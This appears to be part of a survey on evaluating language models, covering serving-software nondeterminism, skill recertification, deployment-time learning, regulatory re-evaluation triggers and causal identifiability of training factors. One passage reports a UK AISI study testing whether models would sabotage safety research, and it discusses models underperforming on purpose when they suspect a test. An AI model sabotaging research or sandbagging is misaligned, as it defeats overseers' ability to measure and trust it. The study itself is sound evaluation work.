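A model's answers can change even when its weights stay the same. Different serving programs, which load a model and run it for users, add up the same numbers in different orders. Computers round after each step, so the totals differ slightly. Grouping several users' requests into one batch can have the same effect.

Blagojevich and Sunderland measured these effects separately on 2,400 questions:

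| What changed | Answers changed, 9-billion model | Answers changed, 27-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of the same serving program | 0 to 20 | 0 to 22 |
| Different serving program | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batches of eight instead of one | 8 | 15 |
| Different low-level routine for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 139 | 84 to 136 |

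Changing the serving program mattered less than 8-bit quantisation, contrary to the prediction that it would matter at least as much. Still, the software effects are large enough to distort a comparison. On the full set of questions, moving the uncompressed 27-billion-parameter model to another program changed about 155 answers, so software probably accounts for a good part of the 264 changes under Q8_0, the 8-bit format.

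One restart isn't enough to show how much a model's answers vary between identical runs. Across three starts of the same 4-bit version with identical settings, one pair of runs differed on 4 answers and the other two pairs on 22. Blagojevich and Sunderland recommend running the original and compressed models on the same program and repeating the compressed model's test after more than one restart.

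These models answer by picking one option. When a model writes long text, an early difference changes everything that follows, and the effects can be much larger. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a study by Pape and colleagues in which changing only the serving program moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. They also cite Patodiya's work on agents whose serving software reused stored calculations from earlier requests. Repeated runs of the same agent diverged in 37.4 percent of episodes at 16 bits and 82.5 percent at 4 bits.

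Differences in serving software can therefore affect scores and rankings from different laboratories, independently of training. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, changing this software doesn't change the model, because the software is part of the background conditions of the test. For a score to describe the product, the developer has to test the model on the software that customers will use.

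### Recertifying an agent's skills

Many agents use stored skills, which are small programs or sets of instructions tuned for one model. When a developer switches the agent to a new model, each skill may help more, help less or do harm. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines this in agents that operate desktop software. These agents' skills tell the model to zoom in on part of a screenshot before it clicks.

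The value of a skill on the new model is a causal claim about how much using it raises accuracy:

value = average of (F − D)

F is 1 if the new model clicks the right place using the skill and 0 if it doesn't. D is scored the same way for a direct click without the skill. Measuring F takes the most computation, because each skill needs two to four requests to the model for every task.

The cheap alternative is replay. The developer keeps the zoomed-in images that the old model chose, shows them to the new model and asks only for the final click, which takes one request per task. If R is the result of that click, then

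replay estimate = average of (R − D)

bias = average of (F − R)

The bias arises because replay reuses the images from wherever the old model zoomed in. If the old model zoomed in on the wrong part of the screen, the new model has almost no chance of finding the target in those images, although it might have found the target by zooming in elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues tested five skills on two model changes, from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 and from Sonnet 5.5 to Opus 5.5. Replay was most biased for the change from Haiku to Sonnet on UI-Vision, one of their two benchmarks. There, the stored images did not include the target on 18 percent of tasks. On those tasks, replay was right 7.5 percent of the time, compared with 44.8 percent for the full skill on the new model. On the other tasks, the two differed by only 0.3 points on average. Overall, replay therefore undervalued the skills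 by about 7 points, enough to make a useful skill look harmful.

Without knowing the answers, a developer can't check directly whether the old images missed the target. As a partial substitute, the developer can compare the replayed click with the new model's direct click and the old model's original click. These all roughly agreed on 71 to 89 percent of tasks, and on those tasks the average bias across skills was between −1.2 and +1.8 points. The bias is small partly by definition, since replay can't be far wrong where it agrees with a model that is usually right. The estimates for single skills were too imprecise to rely on.

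The effect of a skill depended more on the benchmark than on the model. Every skill raised accuracy by 10.4 to 17.7 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, which has larger screenshots, but the same skills lowered it by up to 10.4 points or made no difference on UI-Vision. Changing the model did not detectably switch any skill between helping and harming.

That does not show that the skills kept their value. Their effects changed by up to 6.9 points on the final test set, and the researchers could not show for any skill that the change stayed within 5 points. Individual outcomes changed more. With some skills, Sonnet and Opus differed on up to 17.4 percent of tasks, compared with up to 10.4 percent between repeated direct runs of one model.

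Replay worked well for deciding which skills to keep, though partly by luck. In three of four settings, the decision made for the old model was still the best, and replay led to the same decision. In the fourth, the old decision kept skills that lowered the new model's accuracy on new applications. Replay happened to exclude some harmful skills there because it tends to undervalue skills. Correcting replay with a sample of full runs didn't reliably improve the decisions on the same budget.

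When the model changed from Haiku to Sonnet on UI-Vision, full retesting used 356 requests per skill, compared with 192 for replay, yet led to worse decisions. It kept two skills that looked neutral or slightly helpful in the 12 applications used for retesting but lowered performance by 5.6 and 10.4 points in new ones. A small retest on the new model can therefore be more misleading than an old result.

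No skill's effect detectably reversed in the study, so it can't show how replay performs when one does. The study also covers only moves to a larger model from the same company. After a move to a weaker model, the stored images would come from a better searcher than the new model, so replay might overvalue the skills.

### Models that learn while in use

The alterations discussed so far each happen at a definite moment, so an evaluator can test the model before and after. A model that learns during deployment has no such moment, because its weights keep changing in response to users. Chatbots that remember a user's name or look up a document don't learn in this sense, because they only add information to the prompt.

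The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then keeps learning from its users. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, often with good reason, and it gradually refuses less. After six months, the test results no longer describe the model's ability to exploit flaws or how often it refuses. The post says such learning had not yet arrived at scale for frontier models.

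An evaluation of a learning model has something like an expiry date. If the score is s, the danger threshold is c and the model gains r points a week, the verdict "below the threshold" lasts for

(c − s) / r weeks

A model that scores 57 and gains half a point a week would reach a threshold of 65 in 16 weeks. But nobody knows the weekly gain in advance, and it can jump if many users suddenly start using the model for a new kind of work.

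One of the initiative's proposals is a drift bound, which would require a new evaluation once the model had moved a set distance from its tested state. The research on compression suggests that this distance can show that many answers have probably changed, but not whether the model has become more dangerous. It also suggests that a bound measured on everyday conversations could miss a change in one narrow skill. If the model is instead tested continuously and also learns from the tests, it may learn to pass them, which is contamination during deployment.

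### When the rules require a new evaluation

Regulators and companies have to decide which changes justify repeating an evaluation. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect in August 2025, models released before then have until August 2027 to comply, and enforcement started in August 2026.

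The Code has two levels of testing. Developers carry out "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. They choose the trigger points and must justify them. The chapter suggests defining these points by "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances", where affordances include access to tools.

A developer must do a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and another when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the risks being acceptable "has been materially undermined". The chapter's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities through further post-training, new tools or more computing power per answer, as well as new findings that cast doubt on the original tests. If the developer changes the model on purpose, it must finish the new assessment before releasing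 the change.

For a developer's most capable models, a full assessment is also due at least every six months. The developer can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. That last status has three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question.
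2. Its scores on light benchmarks of general and risk-related ability are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's.
3. The developer knows of no other difference that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

The score condition is strict if the margin really is negligible. If an updated model is exactly as capable as the reference and has a 50% chance of scoring higher on each test, the chance that it scores higher on none of ten independent tests is about 1 in 1,000. Under the chapter, developers may disregard minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, but must also allow a wide safety margin for uncertainty. The exemption therefore suits smaller or compressed copies better than updates meant to improve a model.

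The condition still compares scores, so it can't detect a change in which gains and losses are equal. A model that lost 60 correct answers about harmless chemistry and gained 60 about dangerous steps would pass if one benchmark covered both. Scoring the risk-related questions separately would reveal the change.

The Code prevents one kind of gradual drift. Suppose a developer accepts any update that adds no more than 3 points, and releases ten updates that add 2 points each. Each update passes when compared with the previous model, but the last model is 20 points above the original. Under the chapter, a reference model must itself have had a full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter was published. The developer therefore can't use each lightly tested update as the reference for the next.

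Anthropic has moved from numerical triggers for assessing its models to judgements about their capability. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the October 2024 version called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute" or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the February 2026 rewrite as substantial, and the current rules on timing use neither trigger.

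Under the version of its policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. It also publishes a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, in relation to chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment or automated research. For a model used inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks that significantly exceed those it has already analysed.

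Other developers also scale their testing to the size of the expected change. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practices among the industry group's members, says that developers often assess incremental improvements less intensively than large jumps. They may compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model they judged safe enough to release, which can take a few days. Some skip these assessments for models trained with less than a set amount of compute, unless the model has specialised abilities. New abilities such as operating a computer may call for separate tests even if benchmark scores fall. The report is an overview, so a member's own policy may be stricter or looser.

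| Rule | What triggers a new assessment | Changes it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, full assessment | Market release, a material change, or six months for the most capable models | A change that the developer wrongly considers immaterial |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold effective compute or six months of post-training improvements | A short update with a large effect |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | A jump in one narrow skill between reports |
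| Practice among Forum members | The size of the expected jump in capability | Small gains that add up, if each model is compared only with the last |

The old trigger was easy to check, but it was based on compute, and the same amount of post-training can leave a model's abilities unchanged or change them a great deal. The newer triggers are based on capability, which is closer to what matters. But a developer needs test results to know whether a model has become significantly more capable, so these triggers work only if the developer first runs lightweight tests that cover the skills that might have changed. The Code includes such tests.

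None of these rules lists quantisation or new serving software as a trigger. That seems mostly reasonable for verdicts that a model is below a danger threshold, because none of the eight compressed versions that Blagojevich and Sunderland tested scored higher than its original. Compression is riskier for a customer who relies on particular answers than for a regulator, and these rules aren't written for that customer.

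Small updates may also get less outside scrutiny. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) suggest that for a minor update, it might be enough for outside evaluators to send the model questions and read its answers, with minimal information about how it works. This can reveal whether the updated model has gained a skill that shows up in its answers, but not whether it has become easier to fine-tune into something dangerous, because the evaluators can't train it.

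## Why can some factors not be varied while the others are held fixed?

An update to a model often changes several things at once, such as the amount of data, the learning rate and the length of training. A developer can usually find out which of them raised the score by running enough ablations. But no number of ablations can separate some factors. Their values may be linked by arithmetic, changing one may cause a change in another, or the description of the change may be too vague to specify a particular training run.

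### Compute, parameters and tokens

The compute needed to train a standard language model is roughly

C = 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. As *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains, the factor of 6 covers a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Nobody can double that number and leave both the parameters and the tokens as they were.

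An analyst with scores from many models might still try to estimate a separate effect for each of the three:

score = a + c log C + n log N + d log D

With logarithms to base 10, each coefficient is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase. Now add some number t to c, and subtract t from both n and d. The predicted score changes by

t × (log C − log N − log D) = t × log 6

This is the same for every model, so subtracting t × log 6 from the constant a cancels it. Every prediction is then exactly what it was before, whatever the value of t. These three invented sets of coefficients therefore fit any collection of scores equally well:

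| Compute (c) | Parameters (n) | Tokens (d) | c + n | c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 20 | −8 | −12 | 12 | 8 |

In the top row, compute appears not to matter, and in the bottom row, larger models appear to be worse. Testing more models wouldn't help, because the same equation would hold for all of them. In statistical terms, the separate coefficients are not identified, meaning that the data and assumptions don't determine a single value for each.

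The sums in the last two columns are identified if model size and the number of tokens vary separately. Making the model ten times larger with the same number of tokens adds 12 points, while training a model of the same size on ten times as many tokens adds 8. Each change multiplies compute by ten. The difference n − d is also identified. Making the model ten times larger and cutting the tokens to a tenth adds 4 points without changing compute.

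In models that route each token through a few of many sub-networks, N in the formula counts only the parameters that each token uses. A developer can raise such a model's compute without changing its total parameters or training tokens, but only by having each token use more of those parameters.

"The effect of compute" does have a definite value once someone states how the developer will spend the compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) models the rate at which language models solve benchmark problems. The negative logarithm of that rate falls towards a minimum as models and datasets grow, with one term that shrinks as N^−β and another that shrinks as D^−γ. If the developer always splits the compute between parameters and tokens in the best way, the part above the minimum shrinks as C^−α, where

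α = βγ / (β + γ)

If β and γ are both 0.3, α is 0.15. A developer who uses all the extra compute for tokens would get a different result.

### When every model has the same ratio

Developers can vary parameters and tokens independently, but they often train a whole series of models with the same number of tokens per parameter. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show how much information this loses. They start from a standard formula for the training loss:

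L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first term is the loss due to the model's limited size, the second is the loss due to limited data, and E is the part that neither can remove. If D is always k times N and the two exponents are equal, the formula becomes

L = (A + B/k^α) / N^α + E

Fitting the curve determines only the whole quantity in brackets, not A and B separately. For example, suppose both exponents are 0.3 and every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter. Then A = 400 and B = 400 give the same curve as A = 200 and B = 891. Limited model size accounts for 71 percent of the loss above the minimum with the first pair, but 36 percent with the second. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the predicted loss above the minimum is 1.12 with either pair. If the developer trains that model on 200 tokens per parameter instead, the prediction is 0.96 with the first pair and 0.76 with the second.

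Real exponents usually differ a little (about 0.34 and 0.28 in the study that introduced the Chinchilla scaling laws), so A and B can be identified in principle, but the estimates are extremely uncertain. Kricheli and colleagues conclude that a claim such as "model size contributes X percent and data Y percent" requires training runs that vary both.

They also trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters. One set used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and another combined ten model sizes with 12 dataset sizes in a grid. Formulas fitted to the grid predicted the losses of held-out models better than formulas fitted to the fixed-ratio set in 97.3 percent of comparisons. On Wikipedia text, the fixed-ratio fit implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, where C is compute, and the grid fit implied C^0.68. With ten times the compute, a developer would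 build a model 2.3 times larger using the fixed-ratio fit and 4.8 times larger using the grid fit.

The evidence is weaker than the 97.3 percent suggests, because the comparisons reuse the same training runs and differ only in how the formula was fitted. When Kricheli and colleagues analysed ten public collections of results, grids did better than fixed ratios only about half the time. The algebra for a single ratio is sound, but it is less clear how much a grid improves on several ratios in practice.

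### When one data share rises, another must fall

Suppose a developer trains a model on 50 percent web text, 30 percent code and 20 percent mathematics. The shares must add up to 100 percent. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) points out that raising one share lowers the others, so the effect of one source can't be interpreted on its own.

Dropping the mathematics can therefore mean several things:

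| What happens to the mathematics share | Web text (billion tokens) | Code (billion tokens) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both other sources grow in proportion | 62.5 | 37.5 | 100 |
| Web text takes all of it | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Code takes all of it | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Training is shorter | 50 | 30 | 80 |

In the shorter run, web text and code have shares of 0.625 and 0.375, the same as when both grow in proportion. But the shorter run uses 20 percent fewer tokens, and so 20 percent less compute.

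The choice can matter a good deal. Suppose that, for runs of 100 billion tokens, the score is

40 × web share + 60 × code share + 90 × mathematics share

The model scores 56 when trained on the original mix. Without mathematics, it scores 47.5 if web text and code grow in proportion, 46 if web text takes the whole share, and 50 if code does. Removing mathematics therefore lowers the score by 8.5, 10 or 6 points. None of these is the true contribution of mathematics, because each measures the effect of replacing it with something different.

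Raising the share of mathematics in the training data can also require repeating it. If a model trains on 100 billion tokens and only 10 billion tokens of mathematics exist, a 20 percent share means using all of it twice, and a 40 percent share means using it four times. *LinMix* (2026) notes that returns diminish after a few passes, and that recent methods for choosing a mix therefore cap how far they raise each source. Beyond some point, the results of raising the share of mathematics are partly due to repetition.

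A source's share of the training mix also controls both how many of its examples the model sees and how strongly its errors count in each update. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) separates these effects by keeping the share fixed and multiplying the loss on that source by a weight. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, changing these weights gave a wider range of good trade-offs between abilities than changing the mix did. Some factors that seem inseparable can therefore be separated with a better experiment, but the shares must always add up to one, so no experiment can raise one without lowering another.

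### Which variables can be set independently?

The same difficulty arises outside machine learning. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) gives the example of the hours someone spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. These must add up to 24, so nobody can work more without reducing something else. This makes it impossible to isolate the effect of longer work on health from the effect of less sleep or exercise. The paper observes that the usual framework for causal reasoning doesn't cover constraints of this kind, which hold by definition.

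The philosopher James Woodward has proposed a condition called independent fixability, which rules out such cases. *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience* (Gebharter and Sekatskaya, 2024) states that a set of variables meets this condition if possible interventions can produce any combination of their values. Parameters and tokens meet it, but not when compute is added to the set.

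One data share also can't be varied while all the others are held fixed. Leaving one share off the list doesn't help, because web text and code still can't both have a share of 0.7. The number of tokens from each source works better, because a developer can add 5 billion tokens of mathematics without removing anything, as long as that much text exists. Adding them raises the total number of tokens, and therefore compute, but this doesn't prevent the change.

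The condition matters because Woodward's definition of a direct cause involves changing one variable while other interventions hold the rest fixed. If the list includes compute, parameters and tokens, nobody can carry out that test for compute, though compute may still have an effect. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) discusses arguments that mental states can't cause anything because the underlying physical states already fully cause the effects. He replies that these arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. Similarly, since parameters and tokens determine compute, an analyst shouldn't hold both fixed when asking what more compute would do.

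An impossible experiment is also different from one that we just can't carry out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of the moon's effect on the tides. Perhaps no physical process could move the moon without disturbing the tides in some other way, but we can still use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if the moon were farther away. Similarly, retraining a frontier model on a different data mix may be far too expensive, but there can still be a definite answer to how it would score. There is no answer to how it would score with twice the compute and the same parameters and tokens.

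### Changes that cause other changes

Changing one factor may unavoidably change another, even when no equation ties them together. A compound intervention is a change that can't be made without also changing something else that affects the result.

Researchers often cannot change a model's size while holding everything else fixed, because a larger model may need a different learning rate. The best values of other settings also change with scale. Kricheli and colleagues cite evidence that the best weight decay and batch size depend on the number of tokens per parameter. Finding the best settings at each size also takes a lot of compute. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), the search for good settings used about as much compute as an experiment to fit a scaling law.

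Removing one subject from the training data causes a similar problem because it also removes related knowledge, as with the broad biology filters that O'Brien and colleagues used. Philosophers call an intervention "ham-handed" if it affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the factor of interest. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, discusses obesity. Diet and exercise can both reduce it, but they also affect mortality in other ways, so trials of the two may give different estimates of how much reducing obesity lowers mortality. Dong argues that such a difference doesn't show that obesity has no definite effect. If researchers can measure the side effects, they may be able to subtract them.

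Subtraction can also work for training data. Suppose a filter removes 3 billion tokens of hazardous biology and 5 billion tokens of ordinary biology, the developer replaces both with web text, and the score on a biology test falls by 12 points. A control model that loses only the ordinary biology falls by 5 points. The other 7 points are the effect of removing the hazardous text when the ordinary text is already gone. That effect might be smaller if the ordinary text had stayed, because each kind of text could partly make up for the loss of the other. Subtraction stops working when a single document contains both kinds of biology. A paper on how a virus spreads may help with vaccines as well as weapons, and no filter can remove one use and keep the other.

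A control can also show whether an apparent effect is more than a general reaction to change. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9 percent of cases. When they paraphrased a sentence without changing its meaning, 14.1 percent of the answers changed. Every edit to a patient's gender also edits the wording, so the 14.9 percent figure combines the effects of gender and wording.

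They then used paraphrases as a baseline, as a drug trial uses a placebo. In a reanalysis of an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method did find clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so it can detect a real effect. In a data ablation, a random sample like the one Choi and colleagues used serves as the baseline.

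### Tests that reveal themselves

The content of a test can also be hard to separate from how a model behaves during it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. This measures a tendency rather than a capability, but the same problem affects capability evaluations if a model deliberately underperforms when it suspects it is being tested.

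The researchers, at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish two sources of suspicion. One is the environment, such as unrealistic replies from simulated tools. They could study this separately by taking tasks from their own staff's real coding sessions and rerunning them in the simulation. When asked which of two records came from a test, most models did no better than guessing, and the best was right 62 percent of the time.

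The other source of suspicion is the task itself. All the models still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real use. Souly and colleagues say that this kind of awareness "may be unavoidable", because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do. A request to do such work is therefore a clue that the model is being tested, and an evaluator can't be sure that raising a task's stakes will leave the model's suspicion unchanged.

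This matters less if people later use the model for the same tasks. As Souly and colleagues point out, the model would then probably be just as suspicious in real use, so the test would still represent its behaviour. That argument is reasonable for a model that regularly does safety research, but weaker for one that does ordinary work and only occasionally comes across a chance to cause serious harm, because the surrounding work may make the situation look real.

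Training can change both a model's abilities and how readily it suspects that it is being tested. Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5 percent of cases, compared with 12.7 percent for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. If two models differ this much, a gap between their scores on dangerous tasks could be due to ability, suspicion or both.

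### What is "the same model without X"?

People often explain a score by saying that the same model would have done worse without something, such as its training on code. Even if they mean a similar model retrained without it, the claim doesn't specify a single training run. Someone still has to decide which documents count as code, what replaces them, whether to re-tune the learning rate and whether to repeat post-training with the same examples. Even with one definition of code, three possible replacements, two learning-rate policies and two post-training policies give 12 different runs.

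Suppose the original model scores 62, and a developer tries four of the possible versions:

| Fully specified change | Score |
|---|---|
| Web text replaces code; old learning rate | 55 |
| Web text replaces code; re-tuned learning rate | 58 |
| Mathematics replaces code; re-tuned learning rate | 63 |
| Shorter training without code; re-tuned learning rate | 57 |

"The model would have scored lower without code" is true of three versions and false of one, so it has no definite truth value until someone specifies the version. "The model would have stayed below 65 without code" is true of all four, so the version doesn't need to be specified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a claim about what would happen "if p or q were the case" is true on an interventionist reading only if the result follows from each of them. A vague claim about training can be read the same way, as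 a claim about every reasonable version.

Yang, Levy and colleagues list three remedies from the literature on causal inference that apply here. A researcher can specify the change more precisely until the remaining differences don't matter, try several versions and show that the effect is stable, or estimate an average effect across versions. To compute the average, the researcher must decide how common each version is. In the table, the four versions average 58.25, but a developer who would always replace code with mathematics should expect 63.

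Some factors combine things with opposite effects. Dong's example is total cholesterol, which includes one type that raises the risk of heart disease and another that lowers it. The effect of raising the total depends on which type rises. "More training data" has the same problem if the extra data could be either textbooks or spam. This problem is worse than an imprecise intervention, because even a perfectly precise change to the total would not determine which type changed. The solution is to replace the broad variable with its parts.

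Comparisons between model families can be even vaguer. It is unclear what to change when asking whether a Llama model would have scored higher if it had been a Qwen model, because the two families differ in their data, architecture, tokenizer and post-training. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a similar case, a variable whose values are lizard, kitten and raven, and doubts that anyone has a coherent idea of turning a raven into a kitten. It suggests replacing "being a raven causes blackness" with a claim about the genes that control pigment. Similarly, the question about Llama becomes answerable if someone asks instead how Llama's architecture would score after training on Qwen's data.

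### Is it enough to test the whole package?

Even when there is no definite answer to how much one factor changed the result, there may be one for a complete package of changes. The package fully specifies both training recipes, so a developer can train a model with each and compare the two.

| Claim about one factor | Problem | Claim about a package |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone adds 8 points | Compute can't change while parameters and tokens stay fixed | Ten times the tokens at the same model size adds 8 points |
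| The mathematics text is worth 8.5 points | Something has to take its share | Replacing the mathematics text with web text costs 10 points |
| Size alone adds 12 points | A larger model may need other settings | A model ten times larger, with a re-tuned learning rate, scores 12 points higher |

Some uses of evaluation results don't require separating the effects of each factor. A regulator deciding whether to approve a model needs to know how it scores, not which factor produced the score. Forecasts can also consider the factors together. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) predicts a model's loss from its size, its number of training tokens and the full list of data shares, without needing a separate effect for each data source.

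This reply is completely right for the compute formula. For any model anyone could build, every row of coefficients in the earlier table gives the same prediction, so no decision could depend on which row is correct.

The reply is much weaker when the factors vary together only because developers usually set them that way. Results from models trained on 20 tokens per parameter are enough to predict the next model trained at that ratio. But at 200 tokens per parameter, the two sets of values for A and B give different predictions, and the old results can't show which is right. Similarly, an experiment with a broad biology filter can be used to predict what the same filter will do to a similar model. It is a poor guide to the effect of a more precise filter, because nobody knows how much of the original effect came from removing harmless biology.

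Explanations also require separating a change into its parts. Dong describes how the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman recommend studying diet and exercise instead of obesity, because policy can change those directly. Dong agrees that this is often better for policy, but replies that obesity may explain health outcomes better and lets researchers generalise across studies of different treatments. A developer with a different data mix has a similar need to generalise. If it plans to replace mathematics with code, it doesn't help much to know that another company lost 10 points by replacing mathematics with web text.

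There are also too many packages to test them all. Knowing the effect of each part helps predict the effect of an untested package only when there is evidence about how the parts combine, because the effects of overlapping sources, such as the textbooks and worked solutions, can't simply be added together.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia compare the choice to studying a machine through the knobs on its front. Treating the knobs as the only causes and measuring what each one does avoids the puzzles about constraints, but it gives up on understanding what happens inside the machine. They instead propose declaring a set of elementary actions, each of which counts as a change to one variable, and using these actions to define the causal relationships. For a training run, adding a billion tokens from one source could be such an action.

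The choice of actions is partly a matter of convention, and it affects the conclusions. In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) notes that many methods of causal inference give different conclusions depending on the variables used, and argues that some choices are better than others. For training data, token counts are usually better than shares. If a company reports that it used 50 billion tokens of web text, 30 billion of code and 20 billion of mathematics, another developer can change one of those numbers, hold the other two fixed and see how the score changes.

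## What can be concluded when the model cannot be retrained?

An outside evaluator usually has a finished model and, at best, permission to fine-tune it. A developer that spent most of its computing budget on one training run is in a similar position, because a second run without, for example, the code or mathematics data would cost about as much as the first. Both can measure the model's score and test altered copies, but they have to infer how the model would have scored after different training from other models, small training runs and assumptions.

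### Potential outcomes

*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem using potential outcomes. Y(a) is the outcome if the developer were to make choice a. If a means training with code and a′ means training without it, the effect of the code on the score is Y(a) − Y(a′). A single training run shows only one of these outcomes, so researchers usually try to estimate the average difference over many runs or models. Whether that average can be identified from the data depends on how the developers made their choices.

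The main example is a router, a program that sends each user's query to one of several models. Suppose a router handles 1,000 hard queries and 1,000 easy ones, and sends 90 percent of the hard ones to a large model and 90 percent of the easy ones to a small model.

| | Right on hard queries | Right on easy queries | Right on the queries it received | Right if it had received every query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
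| Large model | 60% | 95% | 63.5% | 77.5% |
| Small model | 40% | 90% | 85% | 65% |

In the log, the small model appears 21.5 points better, although the large model is better at both kinds of query. An analyst who knows how hard each query was can correct for this and calculate the last column. The correction assumes that, among equally hard queries, the router's choice didn't depend on anything else that affects the result. If nobody recorded the difficulty, the effect isn't identified, and more queries would make the estimate more precise without removing its bias.

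Training raises the same problem, because developers who use a lot of code may also build larger or better-tuned models.

### Comparing models that already exist

The easiest evidence to get comes from models that others have already trained. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected the design choices and benchmark results of 92 open base models. They trained a program to predict each model's score, first from its size and number of training tokens alone, and then also from details of its architecture and data. The extra details reduced the average prediction error by 3 to 28 percent, depending on the benchmark.

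Many developers don't publish what their training data contained. Liu and colleagues therefore had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and sorted the texts by type. For models whose training data was known, the share of web-like text they generated correlated at 0.92 with the share in that data. Anyone who can run a base model's weights can use this method, though it was less accurate for finer features of style.

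Models trained on more than about 20 to 25 percent code tended to do better on HumanEval, a programming test, and worse on tests of everyday language. Liu and colleagues suggest 15 to 25 percent as a compromise. But they acknowledge that existing models "intertwine a number of design decisions", that developers choose which models to release, and that popular recipes change over time. A design detail can therefore help predict a model's score without affecting it. For example, one type of layer might predict high scores only because careful developers use it.

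The number of models can also exaggerate the amount of evidence. An earlier comparison, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), covered 77 models from only 21 families. Models in one family usually share most of their data and methods, so for a question about training recipes, the evidence is closer to 21 cases than 77.

Liu and colleagues tested two of their findings by training models with 460 million parameters on different data mixtures. The results for code largely matched their predictions. Liu and colleagues had also predicted that more web text would make models less truthful, but by one measure a model trained on 50 percent web text did slightly better than one trained on 30 percent. These experiments are better evidence than the comparison of 92 models, but each run used only 10 billion tokens.

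### Comparing models that share a base

Looking only at models fine-tuned from the same base model can make such comparisons fairer, because it holds the effect of the base constant. A strong base tends to raise the scores of all models built on it, so across a whole leaderboard, instruction-following and mathematics scores will rise together even if neither ability affects the other.

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, applied this idea to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which listed 4,576 models with scores on six benchmarks. They identified the original base model for 3,360 of these. In their main analysis, which covers more than 1,500 models, they draw their conclusion from the descendants of four base models, two Llama and two Qwen.

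Their method has three steps:

1. Within each group of descendants, separate the benchmark scores into three independent sources of variation.
2. Look for three underlying abilities that relate to the benchmarks in the same way in every group, and that can be put in an order where each ability depends only on earlier ones.
3. Try the possible orders and keep the one that fits best.

Using several base models is essential because many causal orders could explain the scores of models built on just one. The strength of the causal links differs between base models, and these differences rule out most of those orders.

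The best fit was a chain in which general problem-solving affects instruction following, which affects advanced mathematics. Jin and colleagues tested the second link by fine-tuning models on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 50 | 23 | 28 |
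| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 | 55 | 29 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 63 | 13 | 12 |
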